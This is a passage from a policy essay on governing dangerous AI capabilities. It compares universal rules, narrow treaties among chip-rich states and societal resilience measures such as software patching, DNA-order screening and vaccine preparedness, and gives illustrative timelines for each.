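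Governments do make such mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. American companies had a good argument against the restrictions because foreign companies could sell strong encryption that they could not. Under a universal ban, they would have had no such foreign competitors to point to.

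A post on *Econlib* (2005) makes the same argument about political freedom. As long as free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to outside influence or fall behind, so the post identifies movement towards world government as the great political danger. The argument applies less to a treaty on dangerous AI models, which is far from world government, than to a body that could decide which models anyone on Earth may use.

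### Using the delay to prepare

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out attacks that kill thousands or even millions. She rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent it from spreading, because the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Toner says that something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

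Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by delaying the spread, and she supports limited efforts to do both. But she wants them to focus mostly on using that time to prepare. Against cyberattacks, they could help power and water companies improve their security, build the best AI models into defensive software, and plan how to recover. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks sooner, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

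Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort such measures by when they take effect. Take a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive, for example through agreements to track and prosecute the attackers.
- **Defence** stops an attempted attack from succeeding, for example by using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software.
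- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup power for hospitals and practice at restarting the grid.

Most of these measures work whichever country the model came from. They would have helped against the ILOVEYOU worm even though the Philippines had no computer-crime law at the time. They would also help against attackers who use models that are already public.

Neither work gives a cost or timetable for its measures, so their cost is hard to compare with that of universal rules. Kapoor and Narayanan think that building resilience would be far less burdensome than strictly enforcing limits on AI, but they give no figures either. They explain that governments neglect resilience because an official can restrict a few AI companies with one order, while better defences need new laws, money and cooperation among thousands of organisations. Bernardi and colleagues note that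 society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

The delay may also be too short. Toner warns that someone might suddenly find a way to make already-public models much better at hacking. ARTEX, the program that turned DeepSeek into a faster hacking tool, is a modest example.

### Patches and vaccines

Defence works best against flaws in widely used software, because one company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days. Attackers and defenders can also use the same tools to find flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws faster than any human could, and making them freely available has helped defenders, who often have better access to the systems they are testing.

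A software fix protects only those who install it. Microsoft released a fix for the main flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited in March 2017, but two months later the worm spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw, and AI could help them exploit it before slower organisations update. Some hospitals and factories depend on old equipment that no longer gets updates, and they may need years to replace it.

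Biological defence is slower. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and almost eleven months later Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. Health agencies have since adopted a target of developing a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days.

Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If ten people are infected and the total doubles every week, it reaches about 164,000 after 14 weeks. If masks and early detection stretch the doubling time to two weeks, it reaches only 1,280. Measures that are ready before the attack therefore matter more than a later vaccine.

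The release lag of four to seven months is a rough estimate of the time available for defences. A publication rule binding the United States and China might add ten months to two years, for a total of 14 to 31 months. The table compares these periods with how long different defences might take. The first three defence times are assumptions, and the last is how long the Covid-19 vaccine took.

| Defence | Time needed | Ready in 4–7 months? | Ready in 14–31 months? |
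|---|---|---|---|
| Fix common software and install the update | 3 months | Yes | Yes |
| Stockpile protective equipment | 12 months | No | Yes |
| Replace a hospital's outdated computers | 24 months | No | Perhaps |
| Develop a vaccine for a newly designed pathogen | 11 months after the first cases | No | No |

Nobody can start developing the vaccine until the pathogen appears, so extra time before then helps little with that work. Governments could still use that time to build factories and test vaccine methods that they could adapt quickly.

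Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker with a model still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to put into words. Governments can act at each of those steps. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines. Unlike model weights, synthetic DNA has to arrive in the post, so a country can refuse parcels from companies that do not screen their orders.

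Defence can do little against some harms. Bernardi and colleagues note that people have already used open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. A website can remove such an image, but the victim has already suffered. Election fraud is easier to remedy, at least in principle. Bernardi and colleagues list four countries, including Germany and Malawi, that have rerun elections, although a court must first establish that something went badly wrong.

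### Can every state afford to defend itself?

Defence also has weakest links. Writing a software fix is a best-shot problem, since one good team can do it for everyone, but each organisation has to install the fix itself. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended even in the United States. Poorer countries have less money to protect theirs.

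A country with weak defences against cyberattacks mostly puts its own people at risk, but it can also endanger people elsewhere. In 2016 attackers hijacked cameras and routers in many countries and used them to knock large American websites offline. Still, a bank in Germany can partly protect itself whatever happens in Haiti, like the islander in Brooks's example who builds a dike around his whole property.

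Disease control is closer to a true weakest-link problem, because an outbreak that one country fails to detect can spread everywhere. Covid-19 vaccines went first to those who could pay for them. By the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

These gaps should be easier to close than gaps in AI rules, because hardly any government profits from leaving its hospitals open to attack, while one can profit from hosting a lax data centre. Most governments would accept free vaccines, security software and training, so richer states would mainly have to pay for them, as they did for smallpox eradication in Somalia. This spending would also protect the richer states.

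A government that expects travel bans may still hide an outbreak. Several countries restricted flights from southern Africa in November 2021 after South African scientists reported the Omicron variant. Rich countries might also prefer to spend the money at home. But a government can accept a vaccine factory without changing its view of open-source software or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

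### Binding only the states that matter

A narrower agreement would be a middle course between universal rules and defence alone. The United States, China and perhaps ten states with enough chips could control the training and publication of the most dangerous models, while every country prepared for their eventual spread. Both rival works recommend something close to this. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, and Toner favours delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities if governments use the time well.

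A dozen governments could agree sooner than 190, and countries outside the group could show whether its rules were too strict. But those countries would lose access to new models without having had a vote. The members could reduce the unfairness by letting the restriction on each capability expire once defences were in place, and by helping poorer states pay for those defences.

Such an agreement would be enough protection against a dangerous capability if defenders could finish their work before developers outside the group matched that capability. Suppose a new model can break into hospitals that run outdated computers, and replacing those computers takes 24 months. A release lag of six months plus a delay of 20 months would let hospitals finish with two months to spare. If the delay were only ten months, they would finish eight months late. If nobody had signed the agreement when the model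 appeared, some of that time would pass before it took effect.

The agreement would fail sooner if developers gathered in one state outside it, as in the forty-state example. Members could make it harder for developers to move by controlling chip exports and requiring companies to follow the rules wherever they trained their models, but they would have to bring new host states into the agreement as those states acquired enough chips.

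A narrow group of states is least likely to be enough when a capability lets one person cause an epidemic and no good defence exists. On the earlier assumptions, almost any state could host the training for a $100 million capability within about two to four years. Before then, governments would need either to bring nearly all those states under the rules or to control another step the attacker could not avoid, such as buying DNA.
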